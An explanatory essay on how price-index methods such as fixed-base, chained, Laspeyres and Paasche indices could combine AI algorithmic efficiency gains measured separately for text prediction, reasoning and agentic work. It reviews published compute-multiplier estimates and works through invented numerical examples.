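# Fixed-base and chained indices for combining AI efficiency gains across skills

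## Why a single efficiency number needs weights

Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, which researchers call training compute. Over time, they find ways to reach the same performance with less compute, such as a better network design or cleaner training text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the standard definition that one model is more efficient than another if it takes less compute to reach the same performance. It cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year.

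That definition works well for one kind of task, but a new training method can help some tasks much more than others. It may cut the compute needed to solve maths problems tenfold and have almost no effect on the compute needed to predict the next word of a newspaper article. Combining the two gains into one figure requires an average, and an average needs weights. Government statisticians face the same problem with consumer prices, because bread and television prices rarely change by the same factor, and most of the theory about choosing weights comes from their field.

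### Compute requirements, multipliers and effective compute

In an index, a skill is a family of tasks that evaluators score together, at a stated level of performance. An example is answering 60% of a particular set of competition problems correctly, since "mathematics" alone is too vague. The level matters because some improvements cut training compute by a larger factor in big runs than in small ones.

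The compute requirement of a skill is the training compute a developer needs at a given date to reach the stated level. Suppose that scoring 60% on the competition problems takes $10^{24}$ operations in January 2024 and $10^{23}$ in January 2026. The compute multiplier is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement between the two dates, so here it is 10. "Algorithms" is a loose word here. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the saving probably comes from better training data.

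Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since a reference date. If a developer spends $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations on a training run in January 2026, and matching its performance on the competition problems with January 2024 methods would have taken $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, then the larger figure is the run's effective compute in January 2024 terms. The same run has a different effective compute for a skill with a different multiplier.

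GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, provides a real example of a multiplier. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given capability. They report that the training compute required to match GPT-2 at text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out to about 2.5-fold a year. They also say that a fuller accounting would include what models can do beyond text prediction. Combining those capabilities into a single efficiency number requires averaging.

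### Reading the requirement as a price

A compute requirement behaves much like a price. It is what a developer pays, in operations, for one unit of a skill. Price statisticians divide the later price of a good by the earlier one and call the result a price relative. For skill $i$ with multiplier $m_i$ the relative is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{m_i},$$

so a multiplier of 10 gives a relative of 0.1. A price index is a weighted average of such relatives, and the overall efficiency gain is one divided by the index. If the index falls from 1 to 0.05, the gain is 20.

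The weights are more open to dispute here than in a consumer price index. A household survey can record what people spend on bread and on televisions, but a single training run produces many skills at once, and there is no record of how much of the compute went to reasoning and how much to predicting text. Someone has to estimate those shares or simply choose them.

### Anywhere between 4 and 100

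Take two skills and two dates. Between the dates the compute requirement of skill A falls 4-fold and that of skill B falls 100-fold, so the relatives are 0.25 and 0.01. Give A a weight of $w$ and B the rest. The index is then $0.25w + 0.01(1-w)$, and the overall gain follows:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Index | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.226 | 4.4 |
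| 50% | 50% | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.034 | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.0124 | 81 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.01 | 100 |

Every row uses the same two measurements. Better data on A and B would make the 4 and the 100 more precise, but would not determine which row to use.

The even split gives a lower figure than most people would guess because skill A accounts for nearly all the compute still needed at the second date. A developer who uses 1,000 units of compute on each skill at the first date needs 250 for A and 10 for B at the second, or 260 instead of 2,000. If B then needed ten times less compute, the total would fall only to 251 and the gain would rise from 7.7 to 8.0. Cunningham and colleagues add up compute in the same way for two algorithms that a training process needs together. Once one of them uses little compute, further progress on it barely reduces the total.

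An even split also needs a date. Picture a different developer, whose spending is even at the second date, with 100 units on each skill. At first-date requirements the same purchases would have cost 400 units for A and 10,000 for B. That is 10,400 units then against 200 now, a gain of 52. Both developers split their compute half and half, and one gets 7.7 where the other gets 52. (Formulas differ too: a geometric average of the two multipliers with even weights gives 20.)

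The terms for these choices come from price statistics. The basket is the set of skills, levels and amounts for which the index tracks the total compute needed. The first developer's basket holds the amount of each skill that 1,000 units of compute produced at the first date. A weight is a skill's share of the index at a given date, and the weights sum to one. The base period is the date whose basket or weights an index keeps.

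A fixed-base index compares every date directly with one base period. To measure the gain from 2024 to 2026, a statistician calculates what the 2024 basket would require in 2026 and ignores 2025. A chained index compares neighbouring dates, updates the weights for each comparison, called a link, and multiplies the results. If the gain is a factor of 3 from 2024 to 2025 and, with fresh weights, a factor of 4 from 2025 to 2026, the chained gain is a factor of 12. The two methods generally give different answers from the same data.

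### Text prediction, reasoning and agentic work

Real indices would cover more than two skills, but three are enough to show most of what can happen.

A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage of training, in which it repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The usual score is perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Evaluators take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then average the results. This average is log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss, and perplexity is its exponential. If the model gave "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4, the negative logs are 2.08, 0.69 and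 1.39, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this score for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Converting a fall in log-perplexity into a compute multiplier requires knowing how much extra compute the old methods would have needed to produce the same fall. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute.

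Reasoning means working through a problem in steps before answering, as in mathematics, science questions and programming puzzles. The usual score is the share of correct answers on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Developers have improved reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the line between "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" models is not clean. Heavier reinforcement learning, models that write out their intermediate steps, and larger budgets for inference compute (the compute a model uses while answering) all arrived within the same few months.

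Agentic work means longer jobs that a model does with tools over many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. The evaluation group METR scores it by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. OpenAI's older o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* adds that METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task. The stated level of an agentic skill should therefore include the inference allowance, because otherwise the effect of a larger allowance could be mistaken for better training.

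The three skills clearly don't move together. The best single illustration is probably a pair of OpenAI models that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same pattern in the whole OpenAI series: GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on perplexity, so nearly all the progress between them must have come from later stages of training. (Mowshowitz also notes that models which cut text into tokens differently are hard to compare on this score, and OpenAI changed its method in that period.)

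In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how far the measures drift apart for models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 such reasoning models and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, to their perplexity and release date. At unchanged perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. So measuring only text prediction would miss about half of the improvement, at least among open models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models.

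*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measured improvements made after pretraining by the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. It warned that an improvement equivalent to five times the training compute on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as actually using five times the compute, since many such improvements, like teaching a model to use a calculator, help in only one domain.

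### Who relies on one figure

Despite this, a lot of work on AI uses a single efficiency gain. Forecasters multiply it by the growth of physical compute to get the growth of effective compute. With the figures in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2- to 6-fold, so effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold. The choice of gain can shift forecast dates a great deal. The Epoch AI essay cites a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra, whose original median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and a critic's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress.

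Some forecasters derive the gain from the skill they care about. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the growth rate of METR's time horizon, divides it by the responsiveness of the horizon to compute, and subtracts the growth of physical compute. This leaves algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. As an index, this puts all the weight on agentic work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead measured gains on a suite that aggregates ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They found that data improvements from 2019 to 2025 were worth a factor of 12 in compute and model improvements a factor of 3.7. Those numbers already include the weights implied by the suite's averaging.

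The figure is also used in models of whether AI systems that help improve algorithms could set off self-reinforcing acceleration. In the version by Cunningham and colleagues, this depends on whether the product of three terms exceeds 1. One term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They list efficiency estimates of 3-fold a year for pretraining and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for all of training. Using 10 instead of 3 multiplies this term by about 2.1 (the ratio of the logarithms), which could easily push the product above 1. They also separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones drive the feedback loop, so an index built for this purpose should probably give little weight to anything else.

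Some proposals to limit AI capability restrict training runs above a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a threshold must fall as efficiency rises, and cites estimates that efficiency grows 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If the threshold started at $10^{26}$ operations, a regulator who trusts the low estimate would lower it to about $10^{25}$ after two years, and one who trusts the high estimate would lower it to about $3 \times 10^{22}$. Much of that spread is measurement error, though some may arise because the studies track different capabilities.

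A newer idea is to limit a measure of the model itself instead of compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare perplexity with one another and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, and stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements besides perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would give text prediction a weight of one and reasoning and agentic work a weight of zero, so developers could keep improving reasoning and agentic work without exceeding the limit. If Ivanov's result for open models held generally, such a limit would at most halve the speed of AI progress.

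## Measuring the compute multiplier for each skill

An index that covers text prediction, reasoning and agentic work needs a compute multiplier for each, ideally between the same two dates. Researchers have spent years measuring the multiplier for text prediction, but they have measured it for only a few pairs of models in reasoning and hardly at all in agentic work. Nobody appears to have published an index that applies price-index formulas to these multipliers, so anyone who builds one has to start from estimates made for other purposes.

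### From a score to a multiplier

Most of these estimates are of a quantity called the compute-equivalent gain. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a language model trained with method A needs 3 times as much compute as one trained with method A′ to reach the same pretraining loss, so A′ has a gain of 3 relative to A. When A stands for the best methods at one date and A′ for the best at a later date, the gain is the compute multiplier between the two dates.

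Usually nobody has trained an old-style model that is as good as the new one, so researchers have to estimate what it would have cost:

1. Choose a benchmark for the skill and collect the scores of several models that used similar methods and different amounts of compute.
2. Fit a curve that gives the score as a function of training compute. For a benchmark scored from 0% to 100% the curve is S-shaped.
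3. Take a newer model and find the compute at which the curve reaches its score.
4. Divide that compute by the compute the newer model used.

If $g(C)$ is the fitted score of the old methods at compute $C$, and the newer model scored $s'$ with compute $C'$, then the multiplier is

$$m = \frac{g^{-1}(s')}{C'}.$$

Suppose the old methods score 35% at $10^{24}$ operations, 50% at $10^{25}$ and 65% at $10^{26}$. If a new model scores 65% with $10^{25}$ operations, the multiplier is 10. If it scored 70% instead, the same curve would give a multiplier of about 23. Five more points on the benchmark would therefore more than double the multiplier, and a change of prompt or testing software could plausibly produce a difference of that size.

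This calculation gives the multiplier at the new model's score, here 65%. An index that tracks the 50% level instead requires measuring the least compute the new methods need to reach 50%. The two multipliers agree only if the new methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every score.

A more direct method, which needs no curve, is to fix a level of performance and record the least compute anyone has used to reach it at each date. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is about 1.7-fold a year. The method works only where developers keep training efficient models at the chosen level, which they rarely have much reason to do.

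### Text prediction

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They assembled data on hundreds of language models and fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of a model's date from the effects of its size and training data. The compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of roughly 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. People usually quote this as 3-fold a year. (The paper's halving time of about eight months gives 2.8, and 22,000 spread evenly over eleven years gives 2.5.)

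Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote two years later, gives a wide 95% interval for the annual figure, from 1.5 to 64. Ho also concedes that the statistical model wrongly treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

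Cunningham and colleagues say that the compute needed to reach a single fixed level of performance, GPT-2's loss, fell 700-fold. They mention this only in a footnote and don't explain how they arrived at the figure.

One way to check a compute multiplier is to compare GPT-2 with nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), nanochat matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, with a training run that costs $73. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000, so the cost fell 600-fold over seven years. The post's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering that gets more out of given chips 2.5, and better data 8. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, so the compute multiplier is 5 × 8 = 40, or about 1.7-fold a year.

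So the multiplier for matching GPT-2 is either 700, for loss, or 40, for CORE. These are different skills, but better data should help more on CORE than on loss, so one would expect the CORE figure to be larger. The split of the 600 is only a guess, and nanochat may use far more compute than GPT-2-level loss now requires. Still, an index shouldn't treat the 700 as a precise measurement.

### Reasoning

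In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used the curve-fitting procedure on o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. They fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute across OpenAI's GPT series, and treated GPT-4o as o1's most likely base model. To match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute, so ignoring it makes little difference to the estimate.

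They then tried other OpenAI reasoning models and two sets of competition maths problems, Mock AIME and MATH level 5. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is essentially the older one plus reasoning training. The gains for Claude were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

These gains varied a lot between benchmarks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was 4 times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Even between the two maths benchmarks, OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME, while Claude gained more on MATH. A single entry for "reasoning" in an index therefore includes a choice of weights between science and maths, and between one maths test and another.

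Reasoning training barely improved some skills. Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models with those of their non-reasoning counterparts on the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks. Scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Over time, reasoning models also showed little advantage on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. The compute multiplier from reasoning training on such tasks is close to 1, and could be below 1 if the training made a model worse. The 10% figure does not measure the share of all useful work that saw no gain, because benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, where reasoning training helps most.

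A reasoning model does better partly because it generates more tokens on each question, but the procedure attributes the whole improvement to training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI compared the model with and without extended thinking and found that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. Since the factors multiply, a total gain of 10 splits into about 3.2 from each.

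This matters a lot when the multiplier goes into an index. If the multiplier in a given year is 2.5 for text prediction and 10 for reasoning, and each skill has half the weight, the relatives are 0.4 and 0.1, their average is 0.25, and the overall gain is 4. Holding thinking time fixed lowers the reasoning multiplier to 3.2 and the overall gain to 2.8.

### Agentic work

No published study appears to have applied the curve-fitting procedure to agentic tasks. The nearest thing is the time-horizon estimate of 3.5-fold a year from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In symbols, with $g_Y$ and $g_C$ for the growth rates of the horizon and of training compute, and $\varepsilon$ for the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

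$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\varepsilon} - g_C.$$

The paper puts $\varepsilon$ at about 0.454. If the horizon doubles every seven months and compute grows 4-fold a year, the formula gives an efficiency gain of about 3.4-fold a year. The gain is 4.9-fold if $\varepsilon$ is 0.40 and 2.7-fold if it is 0.50.

$\varepsilon$ is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from only two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They did run METR's tasks on the Llama models, but less carefully than METR normally does. They also assume that a given percentage increase in compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage at every level, so their multiplier is the same for ten-minute tasks and ten-hour tasks. The data fit this assumption reasonably well, though there are some signs of levelling off at the top.

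The estimate usefully includes some gains from later stages of training, but the Epoch AI essay classes it as "mostly pre-training" because developers publish so little about the compute they spend after pretraining.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page may eventually provide better data, since it includes separate capability scores for maths and software engineering. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Turning these scores into multipliers would require knowing each model's training compute, and estimates of that have been unreliable since 2024.

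### Gains that grow with scale

So far each method has had one multiplier per skill, but Gundlach and colleagues present evidence that the multiplier can depend heavily on how much compute the developer uses. They define the gain as a function $f(C)$, where training with the new method and compute $C/f(C)$ matches training with the old method and compute $C$. A single multiplier is the value of this function at one chosen $C$.

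Their main experiment compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. They trained small versions of both and measured how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target of 2.5. The researchers then extended the curves to the scale of 2023 training runs, about $10^{22}$ operations, and added other improvements, including a better balance between model size and amount of data. They found a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. At $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold.

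Josephson (2025) found a similar pattern in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* On a model with about 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5x gain, measured by loss. Josephson estimates that improvements that need a lot of compute, especially the Transformer, give gains of 10x to 50x or more.

The direction of the effect seems fairly solid to me as a reading of these experiments, but the size is much less certain.

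The Epoch AI essay objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range.

Scale dependence also means that whether we measure any progress can depend on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, a Transformer split into specialised parts, only some of which are active at a time. The multiplier relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody invents anything after the first model, because larger models benefit more from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If ordinary Transformers are the reference instead, the multiplier stays at 2. The base-year problem of price statistics therefore arises even within a single skill, before anyone has chosen weights.

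The same experiments show that multiplying published gains for individual techniques can overstate a skill's multiplier. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small models multiply to 21.7, but when they combined the techniques in one model, the gain was 7.9.

### One rate for many levels

Several studies avoid choosing a skill by using a score that merges many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model a single capability number $C_m$, based on 38 benchmarks, and assume that it rises with the logarithm of training compute $F_m$:

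$$C_m = k \log F_m + b.$$

Here $k$ is the return to compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of $\exp(\Delta b / k)$. Estimates of $k$ from three families of Llama models average 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. These values give a multiplier of about 6 a year.

The multiplier depends almost entirely on $k$, and estimates of $k$ vary widely. Using only the first Llama family gives 5, the second gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The formula also assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues adopt because they lack the data to test it. The merged score also has its own weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the result, even though the questions would be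 the same.

The Epoch AI essay also reports results from the direct method, which tracks the least compute used at each of several capability levels. The central estimate is 10-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies that direct method to models from 2023 to 2025, using a different merged score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each level of the score, the author fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the logarithms of these slopes, with weights the author describes as subjective, gives 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60-fold. The median slope gives 16-fold a year.

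One level has a large effect on the average. In the Epoch AI essay, the line for a score of 45 implies a fall of about 30,000-fold a year (4.5 orders of magnitude). If that level had a tenth of the weight, the remaining levels would average only about 29-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

"Catch-up" in the title refers to how fast the compute needed to reach a level falls once some model has reached it. Part of that fall comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier language model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Whether to include the larger model's compute depends on the developer's position. A developer who can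 already use the larger model doesn't need to train it again, but one who wants to reach a new level first has no such model to learn from.

### Estimates for the whole of training

Cunningham and colleagues list two whole-training estimates. One, 3.5-fold a year, is the time-horizon figure for agentic software tasks. The other, 10-fold a year, is Anson Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and Ho admits it could easily change. Ho tests it against GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, the gain between them would be about a million-fold, which seems far too large for the differences in their design. Ho attributes much of the gain to better data, and much of the rest to using a few scale-dependent improvements at ever larger scales.

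Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic gains were about 4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to run. Its engineers later bring usage back to 60%. Someone inside the company might call the recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who estimates compute from the number of chips and a steady 60% has already counted that recovery as compute. Counting the operations a training run performs avoids the problem.

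Ho's 10-fold figure has no stated skill or level, so it can't serve as an entry in an index, though it could be a rough check on the total. The other estimates have different levels and periods, which an index would have to reconcile first:

| Skill | Level | Period | Multiplier | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Many levels of loss pooled | 2012–2023 | About 3 a year | Statistical model of hundreds of models | Assumes equally good methods at every developer |
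| Text prediction | GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 700 in total, 2.5 a year | Not explained | One low level |
| Text prediction | Loss at the scale of 2023 training runs | 2012–2023 | 3,360 in total, 2.1 a year | Small experiments, extrapolated | Extrapolates about five orders of magnitude |
| Reasoning (science questions) | o1's score on GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o to o1 | 9 in total | Curve fitted to the GPT series | Counts longer thinking as a training gain |
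| Reasoning (science and maths) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores | Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | About 10 in total, range 1 to 100 | Curve fitted to Claude models | Guesses how the two models are related |
| Agentic software tasks | Any time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5 a year | Growth rates of horizon and compute | Return to compute from two model families |
| Merged benchmarks | Most capable models | Up to 2025 | 6 a year | Statistical model | Ranges from 4 to 20 by model family |
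| Merged benchmarks | Many separate levels | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 a year | Least compute used at each level | Depends on the weights given to levels |

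## Building a fixed-base index and choosing the base year

The published multipliers cover different levels and periods, so the example below uses invented figures. It follows one AI developer and three skills, each held at a fixed level, over three dates a year apart.

| | Text prediction | Reasoning | Agentic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, year 0 to year 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Multiplier, year 1 to year 2 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
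| Multiplier, year 0 to year 2 | 8 | 100 | 50 |
| Weight in year 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Weight in year 1 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Weight in year 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The weights are shares of the developer's training compute. For simplicity, we assume the developer uses 100 units of compute every year. Real developers use more each year, but that would not affect the gains, because the formulas use only the shares.

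### What the old basket costs now

A fixed-base index needs a basket from some date. *The Early History of Price Index Research* (Diewert, 1993) reports that Étienne Laspeyres proposed in 1871 taking the basket from the base period, and that Hermann Paasche proposed in 1874 taking it from the current period.

For the Laspeyres version, let $c_i^0$ and $c_i^t$ be the compute requirements of skill $i$ in year 0 and year $t$, and let $q_i^0$ be the amount of the skill that the developer bought in year 0. (One can think of the amount as the number of models trained to the stated level.) The gain is the old cost of the basket divided by its new cost:

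$$G_L = \frac{\sum_i c_i^0 q_i^0}{\sum_i c_i^t q_i^0}.$$

The amounts are hard to observe, but they drop out. A multiplier of $m_i$ means that $c_i^t = c_i^0 / m_i$, and the weight $s_i^0$ is the part of the old total that went to skill $i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the old total leaves

$$G_L = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^0 / m_i}.$$

The Laspeyres gain is a harmonic mean of the multipliers, with base-year weights. In the example, the year-0 basket required 80 units of compute for text, 15 for reasoning and 5 for agentic work. By year 2 the same basket required 10, 0.15 and 0.1 units, or 10.25 in total, so the gain is 100/10.25, or about 9.8. A developer who wanted to train year 0's models again in year 2 would need about a tenth of the compute.

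### What the new basket would have cost

Paasche's version takes the amounts from year $t$ and works out what they would have cost in year 0:

$$G_P = \frac{\sum_i c_i^0 q_i^t}{\sum_i c_i^t q_i^t} = \sum_i s_i^t m_i.$$

The second step uses $c_i^0 = m_i c_i^t$. The result is an arithmetic mean of the multipliers, with current weights. In year 2 the developer uses 20 units of compute on text, 40 on reasoning and 40 on agentic work. With year-0 methods, the same work would have taken 160, 4,000 and 2,000 units, or 6,160 in total, so the Paasche gain is 61.6. Unlike the figure of 9.8, this measures how many times as much compute year 2's models would have needed with the old methods. It is much higher because the developer has moved compute towards the skills with the largest efficiency gains.

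The year-2 basket is somewhat artificial. It holds twice as much text prediction, 267 times as much reasoning and 400 times as much agentic work as the year-0 basket. Hardly any developer would train 267 times as many models to the same level in maths. Developers would probably use most of the compute to reach a higher level, which a basket of fixed levels can't represent.

It is easy to pair a mean with the wrong weights. Taking the arithmetic mean of the multipliers with year-0 weights gives $0.8 \times 8 + 0.15 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 50 = 23.9$. This would be the Paasche gain if the developer still split compute 80/15/5 in year 2, but the split has changed by then.

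The two formulas also differ in which measurement errors affect them most. If the true agentic multiplier were 500 rather than 50, the Laspeyres gain would rise from 9.76 to 9.84 and the Paasche gain from 61.6 to 241.6. If the text multiplier were 16 rather than 8, the Laspeyres gain would rise to 19 and the Paasche gain to 63.2. A Laspeyres index with an early base therefore depends mostly on text prediction, which has the best data, while a Paasche index depends mostly on reasoning and agentic work.

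### Three baskets, two stories about speed

The base period doesn't have to be the first or last date of a comparison. The developer's year-1 purchases cost 100 units in year 1, would have cost 580 in year 0, and cost 29.1 in year 2. That is an overall gain of 19.9. The full set of costs is:

| Basket | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Gain, first link | Gain, second link | Overall gain |
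|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | 24 | 10.25 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 9.8 |
| Year 1 | 580 | 100 | 29.1 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 19.9 |
| Year 2 | 6,160 | 1,440 | 100 | 4.3 | 14.4 | 61.6 |

The choice of basket changes the trend as well as the total. With the year-0 basket, efficiency progress slowed from 4.2-fold to 2.3-fold. It sped up from 4.3-fold to 14.4-fold with the year-2 basket, because that basket gives agentic work a large weight and the multiplier for agentic work rose from 2 to 25. Anyone reporting whether algorithmic progress is accelerating therefore needs to state which basket they used.

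A fixed basket also tends to show a slowdown even when each skill keeps improving at a constant rate. Suppose text and reasoning each start with a requirement of 50 units, and the requirement for text halves every year while the requirement for reasoning falls tenfold. The basket's total falls from 100 to 30 to 13 to 6.3, so the yearly gains are 3.3-fold, 2.3-fold and 2.1-fold. Reasoning soon makes up almost none of the total, so the yearly gain approaches the twofold gain for text.

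### Machinery output and the price of a computer

Economists learned from measurements of output how much the base year matters. In 1951 the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron estimated the growth of American machinery production between 1899 and 1939. According to *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999), he found that output grew about 15-fold at 1899 prices, or 7.1% a year, but only doubled at 1939 prices, or 1.7% a year.

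The pattern is now called the Gerschenkron effect, and Fenoaltea (2019), in *Of economics and statistics*, traces it to a 1947 article by Gerschenkron. Output usually grows fastest for goods whose relative prices are falling, and early prices give those goods a large weight. In Fenoaltea's example of Italian engineering between 1871 and 1911, production of new equipment grew 10.4-fold, while maintenance, which remained hand work, grew 1.6-fold. New equipment made up 45% of the industry's 1871 output at 1871 prices, but only 18.5% at 1911 prices. As a result, the industry grew 5.6-fold at 1871 prices and 3.2-fold at 1911 prices.

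The effect can appear within a decade. Dikhanov cites US manufacturing, which grew 4.7% a year from 1977 to 1987 at 1977 prices but only 1.6% a year at 1987 prices.

Cheap computers then made the problem severe for US gross domestic product (GDP). Real GDP is supposed to measure the growth of output without inflation, and the traditional method was to value every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, worked out what that method gives for growth in 1998:

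| Base year for prices | Growth of US real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

The economy is the same in every row. But at 1970 prices, the computing power Americans bought in 1998 would have been worth an enormous amount, so a further increase in it looks like a huge increase in output.

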